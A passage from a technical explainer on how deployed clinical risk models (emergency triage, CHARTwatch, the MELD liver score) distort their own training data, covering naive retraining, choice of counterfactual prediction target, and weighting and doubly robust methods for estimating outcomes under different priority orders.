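| 5% prevented share and 1% neglect | 99.5 | 86% | 31% |
| 50% prevented share | 55 | 82% | 23% |

Prevention has little effect at 5%. Neglect adds only four deaths, but all four are patients with low scores. To catch 90% of deaths again, the analysts must lower the threshold until it flags over a quarter of the low-scoring patients. The true effect is probably smaller, because missed deaths tend to score just below the threshold. The reported results still fit this explanation. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity fell from 60% to 48% when the prevented share was 5% and to 41% when it was 50%. Ten times as much prevention increased the loss by only about half, so much of the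 loss seems to come from something other than prevention.

Vaid and colleagues state that retraining impairs a model even without neglect, so neglect is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Part of the measured loss may also come from the test labels. The researchers kept the earlier changes in place when they evaluated each model, and a good model looks worse when some low-risk patients have died of neglect.

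Small samples add noise, because the threshold for 90% sensitivity depends on the lowest-scoring tenth of the deaths. In an interval with 4,000 patients and 400 deaths, that would be 40 deaths. The intervals differ enough that even the model with no effect on care had a specificity of 44% at the first retraining but 60% on average. At a prevented share of 5%, the average relative loss was 20%, which is about half the headline figure and the steadier estimate.

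The two studies also use different measures. The CHARTwatch result is a change in AUROC, while the other study's main result is a change in specificity at a fixed sensitivity, which a few unusual deaths can affect much more. In the kidney scenario, which has both figures, specificity fell by 15% and AUROC by only 4% at a prevented share of 50%.

Neither result applies directly to a triage queue. CHARTwatch alerts staff about one patient without formally moving the others back, although nurses do use its scores when they assign staff to patients. In the running example, longer waits harm 16 (2.1%) of the 760 unflagged patients who would otherwise have stayed well. This is twice the simulated rate of neglect, and the prevented share is 60%. A crowded department with an effective triage model could therefore lose more than either study suggests. There should be little neglect in a department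 where the model adds only minutes to the wait.

### Dropping the patients whom the model affected

All these research groups tried to repair the training data by removing patients whose labels the model might have changed. The groups removed different patients, and the resulting bias depends on which patients they removed.

In Adam and colleagues' first study, removing every flagged patient worked best, coming closest to a perfect correction that removed only the wrong labels. Removing the flagged patients the model was least confident about worked worse than removing positive labels at random. But the test favoured removing flagged patients, because doing so raised the AUROC on this dataset even without a feedback loop.

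Whether the model flags a patient depends only on the patient's inputs, so dropping all flagged patients doesn't distort the recorded risk of patients with any given set of inputs. But it removes every high scorer from the new data. In the running example, the analysts would have no recent records of patients with the warning sign, the group that matters most, and would have to rely on old ones. The remaining 800 patients would still show a risk of 7% instead of 5%, because they waited longer. Few positive labels would be left, making any model harder to fit.

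Vaid and colleagues removed only the flagged patients whose alarms staff had acted on. This mostly restored the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of positive predictive value across thresholds, but not the specificity. With real data there is another problem, because staff choose which alarms to act on. Suppose nurses act on the alarms for 100 of the 200 flagged patients, those who look ill. If these patients have a natural risk of 45% and the other 100 have a risk of 15%, the true average is 30%. Removing the patients who looked ill leaves only those who looked well, so the new model learns a risk of 15%.

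This is selection bias, and it also affects monitoring. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses a sepsis model whose alerts can lead to antibiotics. Checking the model's accuracy only among patients who received standard care gives a biased estimate if staff are more likely to treat high-risk patients. Weighting methods can reduce the bias, but only if the records contain the information staff used to decide whom to treat.

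Colacci and colleagues removed patients who had an alert and then did not deteriorate, since the alert might have prevented the deterioration. They found that this may reduce the damage, but it selects patients by their outcome. In the running example, the analysts would drop 176 of the 200 flagged patients and keep the 24 who deteriorated, so every remaining patient with the warning sign would have a positive label. Adding these records to the 1,000 from before launch would raise the sign's apparent risk from 30% to 37.5% (84 out of 224). After another such quarter, it would be 44%.

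Of the 176 patients removed, 140 would have stayed well anyway. They were false alarms, and without them the next model cannot learn to avoid such mistakes. The AUROC may look fine because the sign still ranks first, but calibration gets worse with every update.

### Marking them instead

The alternative is to keep every patient and add an input that records whether staff acted on the prediction. Vaid and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on this marker and became less accurate on new patients after retraining. Their simulation defines an effective intervention as one that prevents a death. If it marked only the alarms that led to such interventions, every marked patient survived, and the model could learn that the marker means survival. But when the model scores a new patient, nobody knows yet whether staff will act.

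Analysts can set the marker to "not acted on" for every new patient. The model then bases its prediction on past patients whose alarms staff did not act on. If staff tend not to act on alarms for patients who look well, the prediction is too low, as it was when analysts dropped treated patients. Confounding can also make early care look harmful.

The marker also fails when staff always follow the flag. All 200 patients with the warning sign then have the marker and nobody else does, so we cannot tell from the data how much of the 12% risk reflects the sign and how much the early care. Adding the old records, in which the same kind of patient waited and had a 30% risk, solves this only if nothing else changed between the two periods. The marker also doesn't capture the extra wait for unflagged patients, which would need a separate input.

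### Estimating a hospital's own prevented share

A hospital that scored its old patients retrospectively can compare flagged patients before and after launch. If only the model's use has changed,

prevented share = 1 − (risk among flagged patients after launch / risk among flagged patients before launch)

In the running example, the prevented share of deaths is 1 − 12/30 = 60%. Verma and colleagues had the data to calculate this share for CHARTwatch. Among patients with an alert, 10.3% died before launch and 7.1% afterwards, an adjusted relative risk of 0.69. The prevented share would be 1 − 0.69 = 31%, but the confidence interval runs from −2% to 54%.

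That estimate is about three times the 10% in the retraining study. Chance or the choice of label could explain the gap. CHARTwatch predicts death or transfer to intensive care, so if an alert saves a patient's life by prompting a transfer, the patient's label is still positive. A hospital should therefore calculate the share for the label it will train on.

Reviewing individual alerts avoids the comparison between periods but depends on judgment. It also requires many alerts. In Pou-Prom and colleagues' data, 26% of patients with an alert deteriorated. At that rate, a prevented share of 10% corresponds to only about three prevented deteriorations per 100 alerts, in addition to the 26 that occurred. Three out of 29 is compatible with a true share from about 4% to 26%.

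Clinicians' answers are less reliable once they have seen the score. Adam and colleagues suggest recording clinicians' opinions just before and just after they see the prediction, for a random sample of patients to avoid disrupting work. An alert that changed neither the opinion nor the care can't have prevented anything. Routine measures of adherence overstate the model's influence. At St. Michael's, the share of alerts after which staff checked vital signs as often as recommended rose from 65% to 74%, but staff would have checked some of these patients that often without an alert.

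A third estimate multiplies the share of true alarms that changed a patient's care by the share of deteriorations that such care prevents, ideally as measured in a trial. If alerts change care for 40% of the patients who would otherwise deteriorate, and the new care prevents deterioration in a quarter of the patients who receive it, the prevented share is 10%. This estimate requires a record of who saw which score and what they did next. In University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Akhil Vaid recommends that hospitals start tracking the patients whom predictions affect.

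The estimates will rarely agree, so a hospital should work with a range. ACP Internist reports that the journal version advises developers to simulate their updating plan at each site before using it. For a triage model, analysts can take records from before launch, set some aside for testing with their labels unchanged, and alter the rest. They can reverse labels among flagged patients at rates of, say, 5%, 10% and 30%, and add deteriorations among unflagged patients to represent longer waits. The rise in risk among unflagged patients since launch suggests how many to add. If the model retrained on the altered records does worse than the current one on the unaltered records across most of that range, naive retraining is likely to do harm at that hospital.

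## Choosing which risk the model should predict

Analysts who reject naive retraining still have to decide what the new model should predict. If they choose risk of deterioration, they must also specify the care the patient would receive, because the same patient can face a 30% risk in one queue and a 12% risk in another.

The difference can be large. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, fitted several models to the records of 2,045 Dutch dialysis patients. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, the risk of dying within 10 years was 59–62% if nobody received a kidney transplant, but 43% if hospitals kept allocating transplants as in recent years. The risk of dying before getting a transplant was 34%. They also cite a review of 16 models of death on dialysis. The developers of five didn't report how they had handled transplants, so nobody can tell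 what risk those models predict.

### Five possible targets

The notation Y(early) and Y(late) extends to other kinds of care. Y(no model) is 1 if the patient would deteriorate under usual care without the model, Y(untreated) is the outcome with no treatment, and Y(w) is the outcome after a wait of w minutes. Y alone is the recorded outcome. In the table, P is the probability among patients with the same recorded characteristics. The last two columns give the values for the running example.

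| Target | Notation | Warning sign | No warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under current care, with the model in use | P(Y = 1) | 12% | 7% |
| Risk under usual care without the model | P(Y(no model) = 1) | 30% | 5% |
| Risk with no treatment | P(Y(untreated) = 1) | unknown | unknown |
| Risk at each waiting time | P(Y(w) = 1) for every w | 12% if seen first, 30% in order of arrival | 5% in order of arrival, 7% behind flagged patients |
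| Benefit of being seen sooner | P(Y(late) = 1) − P(Y(early) = 1) | 18 points | at most 7 points |

Naive retraining estimates **risk under current care**, whether or not the analysts intended it. A hospital can check these predictions directly against outcomes, and they are the right ones for planning next month's beds. But they stay accurate only while staff keep responding to the same model in the same way. *From algorithms to action* notes that outcome prediction models in general assume past treatment decisions will continue.

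The assumption is dangerous when the prediction is meant to change those decisions. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) describe a project to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The algorithm predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

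In *Precision psychiatry*, the psychiatrists Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) object that critics take this argument too far when they claim that any non-causal model may be futile or harmful. They argue that a prediction model only has to estimate how likely an outcome is. That is a good defence of a bed-planning model, but a weak one for triage, where the score determines who gets care first.

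**Risk under usual care without the model** is closer to what a doctor expects a score to mean. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024), Chislett, Aslett and colleagues assume that users read scores this way. This risk keeps its meaning when one version of the model replaces another, so the 30% in the running example does not turn into 12% at the next update. But once staff see every patient's score, the hospital can no longer observe this risk. To do so, it would have to withhold from staff the scores of some patients, called a hold-out set.

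**Risk with no treatment** suits decisions about whether to treat someone at all. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021, *Invited Commentary*) point out that doctors who offer treatment to high-risk patients implicitly assume the score is the untreated risk. That is wrong if patients in the training data started treatment after the prediction. The developers of QRISK3, a British model of the 10-year risk of heart attack and stroke, ignored statins that people began during those ten years. Someone may therefore have a low score because similar people later took statins. In an emergency department, staff mostly decide when to treat a patient, not whether to, and there are few records of untreated patients.

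**Risk at each waiting time** matches the decision in a queue, which is how long each patient waits. If other patients affect a patient's outcome only by lengthening the wait, Y(w) for a two-hour wait is the same whether a crowd or a low score caused the delay, and it stays the same when the model changes. This would not hold if crowding also made the care itself worse. To estimate these risks, analysts need data on every kind of patient at every length of wait. In the running example, none of the 800 patients without the warning sign were recorded as being seen first.

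A model that rescores patients while they wait needs a slightly different target. *Risk-based decision making* (Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for women in labour: the risk if staff plan a vaginal delivery for the next hour and then follow usual practice, which may include a caesarean. The equivalent in triage is the risk if a patient waits another 30 minutes and staff then follow usual practice. This is close to what a nurse decides. However, including usual practice makes the risk depend on existing policy again, and Luijken and colleagues warn that such estimates carry over only to places with similar policies.

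### Why the patient at highest risk may not benefit most

A queue should rank patients by **the benefit of being seen sooner**, because the order affects only how soon each patient gets care. Suppose two patients arrive together, one with advanced cancer and the other with facial angioedema, a swelling that can block the airway.

| | Risk if seen late | Risk if seen early | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
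| Advanced cancer | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| Facial angioedema | 15% | 3% | 12 points |

A model that predicts risk perfectly puts the cancer patient first. Over 100 such pairs, 38 cancer patients and 15 angioedema patients would deteriorate, 53 in total. In the opposite order the total would be 40 + 3 = 43. (If one patient needs much more of the doctor's time than the other, the department should compare benefit per minute.)

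In the running example, ranking by risk and ranking by benefit happen to give the same order. Being seen first instead of in order of arrival lowers the risk of patients with the warning sign by 18 percentage points. Nobody knows how much being seen first would help the other patients, but their risk is only 7% even with the longest waits, so earlier care can lower it by at most 7 points.

The two patients come from *Development and validation of a score to identify in the Emergency Department* (Challen, Bradburn and Goodacre, 2015), though the percentages are invented. The study covered adults who arrived by ambulance at a hospital in Sheffield and were admitted. Age, temperature and respiratory disease were among the predictors of death within seven days, but none of them predicted potential to benefit from urgent treatment, which depended on pulse, systolic blood pressure and level of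 consciousness. A score built to predict death would therefore rank patients differently from one built to predict potential to benefit.

The measure of benefit is rough. It counted patients who survived after a potentially life-saving intervention and those who died without a decision to limit care, but nobody judged whether the intervention had helped. The measure also depends partly on what staff did, so a triage score could influence it. The sample was small, with 398 patients used to build the benefit score and 227 to test it.

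Randomised trials give better estimates of benefit. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used five of them, on job training, grants for very poor households, a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small school classes. In most, people at higher risk of a bad outcome seemed to gain somewhat more, but the estimates were very uncertain. The class-size trial was the only one in which choosing people by predicted benefit was clearly better than choosing them by risk.

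When Sharma and Wilder let the targeting rule partly see the outcomes in advance, choosing by benefit did better than choosing by risk in all five trials. It usually still did better after they removed records to bias the estimates. No real model can see outcomes in advance, so these results show how much good predictions of benefit would help, not what a hospital can expect. The main obstacle was too little data to predict who would benefit.

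According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), ranking by risk can also fit common moral ideas about who deserves help, and benefit is much harder to estimate. Sharma and Wilder found that where benefit could be predicted well, ranking by risk usually did better than ranking by benefit only if helping someone at the 75th percentile of risk counted at least 4.5 times as much as helping someone at the 25th. A department that ranks by risk because it lacks data on benefit should at least ask its doctors which high-risk patients gain little from being seen early.

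### Prediction under intervention

All these targets except risk under current care concern care that many of the recorded patients did not get. Estimating a patient's risk under a specified course of care is called prediction under intervention. For triage, the model would predict a patient's risk with early care and with late care, and the difference is the benefit of early care.

Adding the wait as an input and changing its value is not enough to predict a patient's risk under a different wait. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues show why with PREDICT, a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk that includes the use of blood pressure drugs. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes these drugs, the model predicts a five-year risk of 15%. Changing the input to "no drugs" lowers the predicted risk to 11%, but stopping the drugs would not protect her. The difference is due to confounding,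 because people who take the drugs tend to have health problems that the model leaves out. The same problem arises in triage when nurses send the sickest patients in early.

Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, found two broad approaches. Analysts can take the effect of treatment from trials and build it into a model fitted to ordinary records, or estimate both the risk and the effect from the records. Trial effects need care because an odds ratio averaged over all patients, even in a sound trial, is generally wrong for a patient with known characteristics. This is true even if the treatment changes everyone's odds by the same factor.

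Working from records alone requires much more than a standard model does:

- **Reasons for treatment.** The data must include whatever influenced both the decision and the outcome, even if it will not be an input to the model.
- **Timing.** The data must show when staff made the decision and when care began, so that follow-up starts at the decision for everyone.
- **Overlap.** Every kind of patient must have had some chance of early care and some chance of late care. Luijken and colleagues note that this is stricter than for an average effect, because it applies to every combination of the model's inputs.

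A model that scores the same patient repeatedly can also count part of a treatment's benefit twice. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a patient whose systolic blood pressure falls from 140 to 130 after starting a drug. The double counting happens if the model subtracts the drug's full effect and also uses the lower pressure. To avoid this, they keep using the reading from before treatment. In the records of 4 million British patients, this made successive predictions consistent, and the model still ranked patients as well as before.

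A triage model that rescores patients after they have received fluids has the same problem, but the solution suits it less well. The solution assumes that blood pressure would not have changed without treatment. That assumption may be tolerable between check-ups, but an emergency patient's blood pressure can fall within minutes.

### Whether a counterfactual target makes retraining unnecessary

Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) argue in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* that predicting counterfactual outcomes avoids the need for repeated retraining. A model changes which patients get early care, but not what would happen to a given patient with late care. So if the models predict the risk under late care, P(Y(late) = 1), the function h that maps the old score to the new one is a flat line. Model A and Model B would stop alternating, and both would predict 30% for late care, provided that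 the analysts could estimate this risk from either set of records.

That proviso is the main objection. While Model A is in use, staff see all 200 patients with the warning sign early, so the new records include none who waited, and analysts can't estimate the 30% from them. Even when some of these patients do wait, the estimate is right only if the analysts have accounted for every reason staff made them wait. No test on the data can confirm this. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues say only the people who made the treatment decisions can confirm it, so analysts have to ask the nurses what they look at when deciding who waits.

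Another objection is that usual care without the model may no longer exist. After five years, experienced nurses may have come to judge patients as the model does, and newer ones may never have worked without it. The 30% would then apply to care the department no longer provides. This is less of a problem for risk at each waiting time because patients still wait for different lengths of time, although the care doctors give them after the wait also changes.

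Chislett and colleagues prefer hold-out sets to causal modelling because, they say, most British hospitals cannot record which actions staff took in response to a score.

The argument also leaves out ordinary drift, because Mishler and Dalmasso assume that the patients and their response to treatment stay the same. A better sepsis treatment would lower the true risk under both early and late care, so the hospital would have to update the model.

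### Fairness measured on observed outcomes

The choice of target also affects checks for fairness. One common criterion, equalised odds, requires the same sensitivity and specificity in each group of patients. Another requires equal positive and negative predictive values. Mishler and Dalmasso prove that a model can satisfy either criterion before launch and fail it afterwards, even if neither the model nor the patients change. This can happen because both criteria use recorded outcomes, which change when decisions change. A criterion that only compares the share of patients flagged in each group is unaffected.

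In their simulated example, a model predicts from income whether loan applicants will become homeowners. Their settings imply that a negative prediction is right 55% of the time in both groups. If lenders respond by raising their approval rate for low-income applicants in the disadvantaged group from 30% to 80%, more of these applicants buy homes. Negative predictions for that group are then right only 29% of the time, so the lenders' help makes the model look unfair.

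The same effect can hide worse care in triage. Suppose a department has 500 patients who speak the local language and 500 who need an interpreter. In each group, 100 patients have the warning sign, with the same risks as in the running example. After launch, staff see all flagged patients early, but treatment starts later for those who need an interpreter.

| | No interpreter needed | Interpreter needed |
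|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations among 100 flagged patients | 12 | 21 |
| Deteriorations among 400 others | 28 | 28 |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 21% |
| Sensitivity | 30% | 43% |

Before launch, the positive predictive value was 30% and the sensitivity 60% in both groups. Now the model seems to work better for patients who need an interpreter, because staff prevent fewer of their deteriorations. Measured against Y(no model), it is still equally accurate for both groups. That conclusion about the model is correct, but it doesn't reflect the nine extra deteriorations, so the department also has to compare outcomes between the groups.

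Mishler and Dalmasso also assume that one patient's outcome does not depend on how staff treat other patients. This assumption fails in a queue, but defining the outcome by the patient's own wait largely fixes the problem.

### Writing down the target

The following steps adapt the checklists of Luijken and colleagues and of van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues to triage. The team should complete them before fitting a model.

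1. **Name the decision and its moment**, such as the order in which doctors see patients, set when the nurse finishes triage.
2. **Define the patients.** Include only those for whom every option is possible, which rules out anyone who needs immediate resuscitation.
3. **Specify the care being compared**, including what happens after the wait ends. "Usual care" needs a place and a period.
4. **Choose the outcome and the time limit**, and check whether staff decisions form part of the outcome.
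5. **List the inputs** that staff will have at that moment, all measured before treatment. List separately the other variables needed to correct for confounding.
6. **State the assumptions, and what would make the target out of date**, such as a new treatment or a change in staffing.

The department in the running example might choose to predict two risks for adults who do not need resuscitation, given their age, vital signs and complaint at triage. The first is the probability that the patient would die in hospital or enter intensive care within 48 hours of triage if a doctor first saw them after two hours. The second is the probability of the same outcome if a doctor first saw them within 15 minutes.

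## Estimating outcomes under a different priority order

The department has chosen to predict each patient's risk with early care and with late care, but every patient in its records received only one of the two. Counterfactual evaluation estimates the missing outcome from the outcomes of similar patients who received the other. This works only if staff sometimes departed from the model's order and the records contain their reasons.

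Suppose that in one quarter staff see only 140 of the 200 flagged patients early. The triage nurse has recorded 100 of the 200 as severe and the other 100 as mild, and staff favour the severe ones.

| | Went in early | Deteriorated | Waited | Deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (100) | 90 | 18 (20%) | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| Mild (100) | 50 | 2 (4%) | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| All flagged (200) | 140 | 20 (14.3%) | 60 | 10 (16.7%) |

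Early care lowers the risk of deterioration by 60% in severe and mild patients alike. The totals in the bottom row differ by only 2.4 percentage points because 64% of the patients who went in early were severe, compared with 17% of those who waited. If all 200 had gone in early, 20 severe and 4 mild patients would have deteriorated, or 12% overall. If all had waited, 50 severe and 10 mild patients would have deteriorated, or 30%.

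### Conditions for using the records

Analysts can recover the 12% and the 30% from the table if three conditions hold. The first two are required for any prediction under intervention. There must be no unmeasured confounding among patients with the same recorded characteristics X (here just severity), and there must be overlap, meaning that P(late | X) is above 0 and below 1 for every kind of patient. The third condition is that one patient's priority does not affect another patient's outcome.

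*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) finds the third condition reasonable for a child welfare hotline, because investigating one family is unlikely to change what happens to another. The condition fails in a triage queue, so estimates there need some care.

Analysts can check overlap by counting patients, but they have no such test for unmeasured confounding.

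### Weighting, outcome models and their combination

**Inverse probability weighting** counts each patient who waited several times over, to make up for similar patients who didn't wait. Let e(X) be the probability that a patient with characteristics X waits, Y the label and n the number of patients. Then

risk if all had waited = (1/n) × sum of Y / e(X) over the patients who waited

One in ten severe patients waited, so each one who waited counts as ten. Half of the mild patients waited, so each of those counts as two. The five deteriorations among waiting patients in each group then count as 50 and 10, which gives an estimated deterioration rate of 60 out of 200, or 30%, if everyone waited. The same calculation for early care gives 18/0.9 + 2/0.5 = 24 deteriorations, or 12%, if everyone received early care.

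**Outcome modelling** predicts the missing outcomes instead. Let m(X) be the risk among patients with characteristics X who waited, which is 50% for severe and 10% for mild patients. Then

risk if all had waited = (1/n) × sum of m(X) over all patients

This is (100 × 50% + 100 × 10%) / 200, again 30%.

With a single yes-or-no characteristic, both methods need only counts. With dozens of characteristics, analysts have to fit a model for e(X) or m(X). Weighting is very sensitive to errors in small probabilities. If the fitted model put the severe patients' chance of waiting at 5% instead of 10%, each severe patient who waited would count as 20 patients instead of 10, and the estimate would rise from 30% to 55%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n reduces the error, but still gives 37%. Errors in an outcome model can be harder to notice. The model is fitted to the 60 patients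 who waited, only 10 of them severe, and then has to predict outcomes for 100 severe patients.

The **doubly robust estimator** starts from the outcome model and uses the weights to correct its errors:

risk if all had waited = (1/n) × sum over all patients of [m(X) + L × (Y − m(X)) / e(X)]

L is 1 if the patient waited and 0 if not. The estimator gives the right answer in large samples if either model is right. Suppose an analyst leaves severity out of one model or both:

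| Model of who waits | Model of risk | Estimated risk if all had waited |
|---|---|---|
| Includes severity | Includes severity | 30% |
| Leaves it out | Includes severity | 30% |
| Includes severity | Leaves it out | 30% |
| Leaves it out | Leaves it out | 16.7% |

In the third row, the outcome model predicts a 16.7% chance of deterioration for every patient, or 33.3 deteriorations among the 200. The ten severe patients who waited had 3.3 more deteriorations than predicted, which weighting increases to 33.3. The mild patients who waited had 3.3 fewer than predicted, which weighting increases to 6.7. The estimate is therefore 33.3 + 33.3 − 6.7 = 60, the correct total.

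*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) tests the three methods on the harder task of estimating a model's AUROC in a population where nobody gets treatment. In its simulation, the true value was 0.784, and a naive check against recorded outcomes gave 0.742. Weighting gave 0.762 when the model of who gets treatment was wrong, and outcome modelling gave 0.777 when the model of risk was wrong. The doubly robust estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true value in both cases. Weighting estimates varied most across simulated datasets, and outcome modelling estimates varied least.

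None of the methods can make up for having few observations. In the running example, the 30% estimate depends heavily on the ten severe patients who waited. One more deterioration among them would raise it to 35%, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 46%. The 12% estimate is much more precise, with a margin of about 5 points either way, because staff saw many patients early.

### Unrecorded severity and missing overlap

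If the nurse had not recorded severity, all three methods would return the raw rates, 14.3% and 16.7%. Even the doubly robust estimator would be wrong, because both of its models would lack severity. The output would look normal, and the analysts would conclude that early care makes little difference, when it actually prevents 36 deteriorations among the 200.

If staff had seen every flagged patient early, e(X) would be zero, and the data would include no flagged patients who were seen later. Weighting and the outcome model both depend on such patients. Statistical software may still produce an estimate by extrapolating from unflagged patients, who lack the warning sign.

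Partial failures are easier to miss. Suppose staff see all the severe patients and half of the mild ones early. The weighting formula for late care then counts only the mild patients who waited and gives a risk of 5%, with no warning that it has omitted the severe half of the population. The analysts should restrict the question to mild patients, because the records can be used to estimate their risk with both early care (4%) and late care (10%).

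*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) takes this approach with child welfare data, treating the conditions as plausible after removing the calls most likely to lead to an investigation. Coston and colleagues argue that little is lost, since nobody needs a risk score when the decision is nearly certain. That is true of a patient in cardiac arrest, but where staff nearly always follow the model's flag, the flag is what makes the decision nearly certain, and removing such cases would remove the flagged patients.

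### Comparing one priority order with another

To evaluate a new rule, analysts keep the patients whose recorded care matches what the rule would have chosen, and weight each by the inverse of the probability of receiving that care. For example, if a rule sends severe flagged patients in early and has mild ones wait, the matching patients are the 90 severe patients who went in early and the 50 mild patients who waited. Of these, 18 severe and 5 mild patients deteriorated. The probabilities of receiving the matching care were 0.9 for severe patients and 0.5 for mild ones, so the estimate is 18/0.9 + 5/0.5 = 30 deteriorations among all 200 patients. There were also 30 deteriorations under the staff's decisions that quarter, but the rule would use 100 early places instead of 140.

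What happens to the other 40 places matters because it can affect how long other patients wait. The estimates take "late" to mean the wait that patients actually had that quarter, which a new order can change. The 30% estimate for all flagged patients waiting therefore applies only to one patient losing priority at a time. If all 200 lost their priority together, everyone else would move up and the waits would be different.

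Comparisons that keep the number of early places fixed are safer. If all 100 severe patients and 40 of the mild ones go in early, the expected number of deteriorations is 20 + 1.6 + 6 = 27.6, compared with 30. The wait for everyone else should stay about the same, as long as severe patients don't take much more of the doctors' time than mild ones.

*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) uses the same matching and weighting to set a lower limit on how good the outcome of a rule's chosen action will be for each patient. The limits are guaranteed to hold for at least a set share of cases, such as 90%. A new patient gets a large weight in the formula when similar patients rarely received the chosen action, and if the weight is large enough, no useful limit satisfies the formula. This helps a hospital because weak overlap then produces an uninformative prediction for that patient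 instead of a confident wrong one.

### Measuring accuracy against unrecorded outcomes

The doubly robust formula also lets analysts measure the accuracy of a triage model as if nobody had acted on it. The part in square brackets is an estimated outcome under late care for each patient. Coston and colleagues put these estimates in place of the labels:

- positive predictive value = average estimated outcome among flagged patients
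- sensitivity = sum of estimated outcomes among flagged patients / sum among all patients

For calibration, they average the estimates among patients with similar scores and compare the result with the scores.

In the running example, 30 of the 200 flagged patients deteriorated, so the recorded positive predictive value is 15%. Their estimated outcomes under late care add up to 60 deteriorations, which gives a positive predictive value of 30%. If 50 of the 800 unflagged patients, all of whom waited, also deteriorated, the recorded sensitivity is 30/80, or 38%. The estimated sensitivity under late care is 60/110, or 55%.

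Coston and colleagues applied this to over 30,000 calls to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide whether to open an investigation, and the label is whether someone refers the child again within six months. The researchers trained a standard model on all the calls, and a counterfactual model only on calls that had not led to an investigation, so that it would predict the risk if nobody investigated. They then evaluated both in three ways:

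| Evaluation | Which model looks better |
|---|---|
| Against all recorded outcomes | Standard |
| Only on calls without an investigation | Neither |
| Doubly robust | Counterfactual |

The standard model underestimated the risk for families whom an investigation had helped. Checking its predictions against recorded outcomes makes this mistake look accurate, because those outcomes include the effect of the help. Restricting the check to uninvestigated calls removes that effect, but it also excludes the families the workers were most worried about.

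Since nobody knows the true outcomes without investigation, Coston and colleagues looked at whether the agency later placed children outside their homes. If half of all calls led to an investigation, as was then the practice, the standard model would have screened out nearly half of the children who were later placed. The counterfactual model would have selected 73% of them for investigation. The same agency decides on placements, and only in investigated cases, so this result is supporting evidence, not proof.

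A naive check against recorded outcomes can also lead analysts to pick the wrong version of a model. In another of Boyer and colleagues' simulations, the true squared error for untreated people was 1.0 for a model fitted with weights and 3.6 for an ordinary one. Measured against the recorded outcomes, the errors were 5.5 and 2.9, so the worse model appeared more accurate.

The researchers found the same reversal in real data from 4,149 participants in an American heart study, where the aim was to predict ten-year cardiovascular risk without statins. The gap was much smaller there.

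| Squared error estimated by | Ordinary model | Weighted model |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Outcome modelling | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| Weighting | 0.109 | 0.099 |
| Doubly robust | 0.090 | 0.087 |

The methods in the last three rows should give the same estimates, apart from chance. Boyer and colleagues take the differences between them as a sign that at least one of the models is wrong. Running all three methods is an easy way to check the models, though agreement would not rule out a confounder that all three omit.

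### Deaths that a liver transplant prevents

A liver waiting list is a triage queue that lasts for months, and its records have the same gap. Eurotransplant, which allocates donor organs across several European countries, ranks patients by their MELD score (Model for End-stage Liver Disease). The score combines three blood measurements: creatinine, which reflects kidney function, bilirubin, a waste product that the liver clears, and the INR, which measures how slowly blood clots. The version in use is

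MELD = 6.43 + 9.57 × log(creatinine) + 3.78 × log(bilirubin) + 11.20 × log(INR)

The model predicts the risk of dying on the waiting list within 90 days, but the patients with the highest scores are the most likely to get a liver within that time.

de Ferrante, van Rosmalen and colleagues (2024), in *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections*, re-estimated the score from the records of 13,274 patients with cirrhosis who were on the list between 2007 and 2019. Among patients listed with a score of 36 to 40, 65% received a transplant within 90 days and 31% died or became too ill for one. Among those listed with a score of 14 or less, the figures were 12% and 2%.

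Earlier revisions of MELD stopped following patients at transplant and assumed that, without it, they would have fared like other patients who had the same blood values at listing and were still waiting. But a patient whose blood values worsen after listing moves up the list, receives a liver and leaves the data. Those still waiting are healthier than their original scores suggest, so the estimated mortality is too low.

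De Ferrante and colleagues corrected for this with weights. They weighted each patient still on the list by 1 divided by the probability of still being there, given the blood values reported since follow-up began. For example, if eight of ten patients with rapidly worsening values have received livers, the other two count as five each. A second set of weights corrects for patients who leave the list for other reasons.

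| MELD score | 90-day mortality without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 12% |
| 25 | 25% | 31% |
| 30 | 54% | 65% |
| 35 | 87% | 95% |

The paper estimates the increase at about 10 percentage points, but it is that large only for scores around 30. At a score of 20, where transplants are less common, the increase is about 2 points.

The weights barely changed the ranking. The revised formula ranks patients slightly better than the current one, with a c-index of 0.790 compared with 0.786 at hospitals whose data played little part in fitting it, but De Ferrante and colleagues attribute this gain to another change. They used the latest blood values in every week of a patient's wait instead of only those at listing, which gave them 67,433 sets of values instead of 9,264.

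So an organisation that only needs to rank patients with cirrhosis could have skipped the weights. Eurotransplant also needs the risks themselves, because it uses them to award points to patients with other liver diseases. If such a patient has a 30% risk of dying within 90 days, the matching score is 26 on the unweighted figures and 25 on the weighted ones, so the unweighted figures would place the patient slightly too high on the list.

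The weighted estimates still depend on the assumption that the blood values capture why some patients got a liver sooner than others. De Ferrante and colleagues didn't test the calibration of the weighted risks, because they thought it was unclear how to do so for a counterfactual prediction.

### Validating predictions when care changes over time

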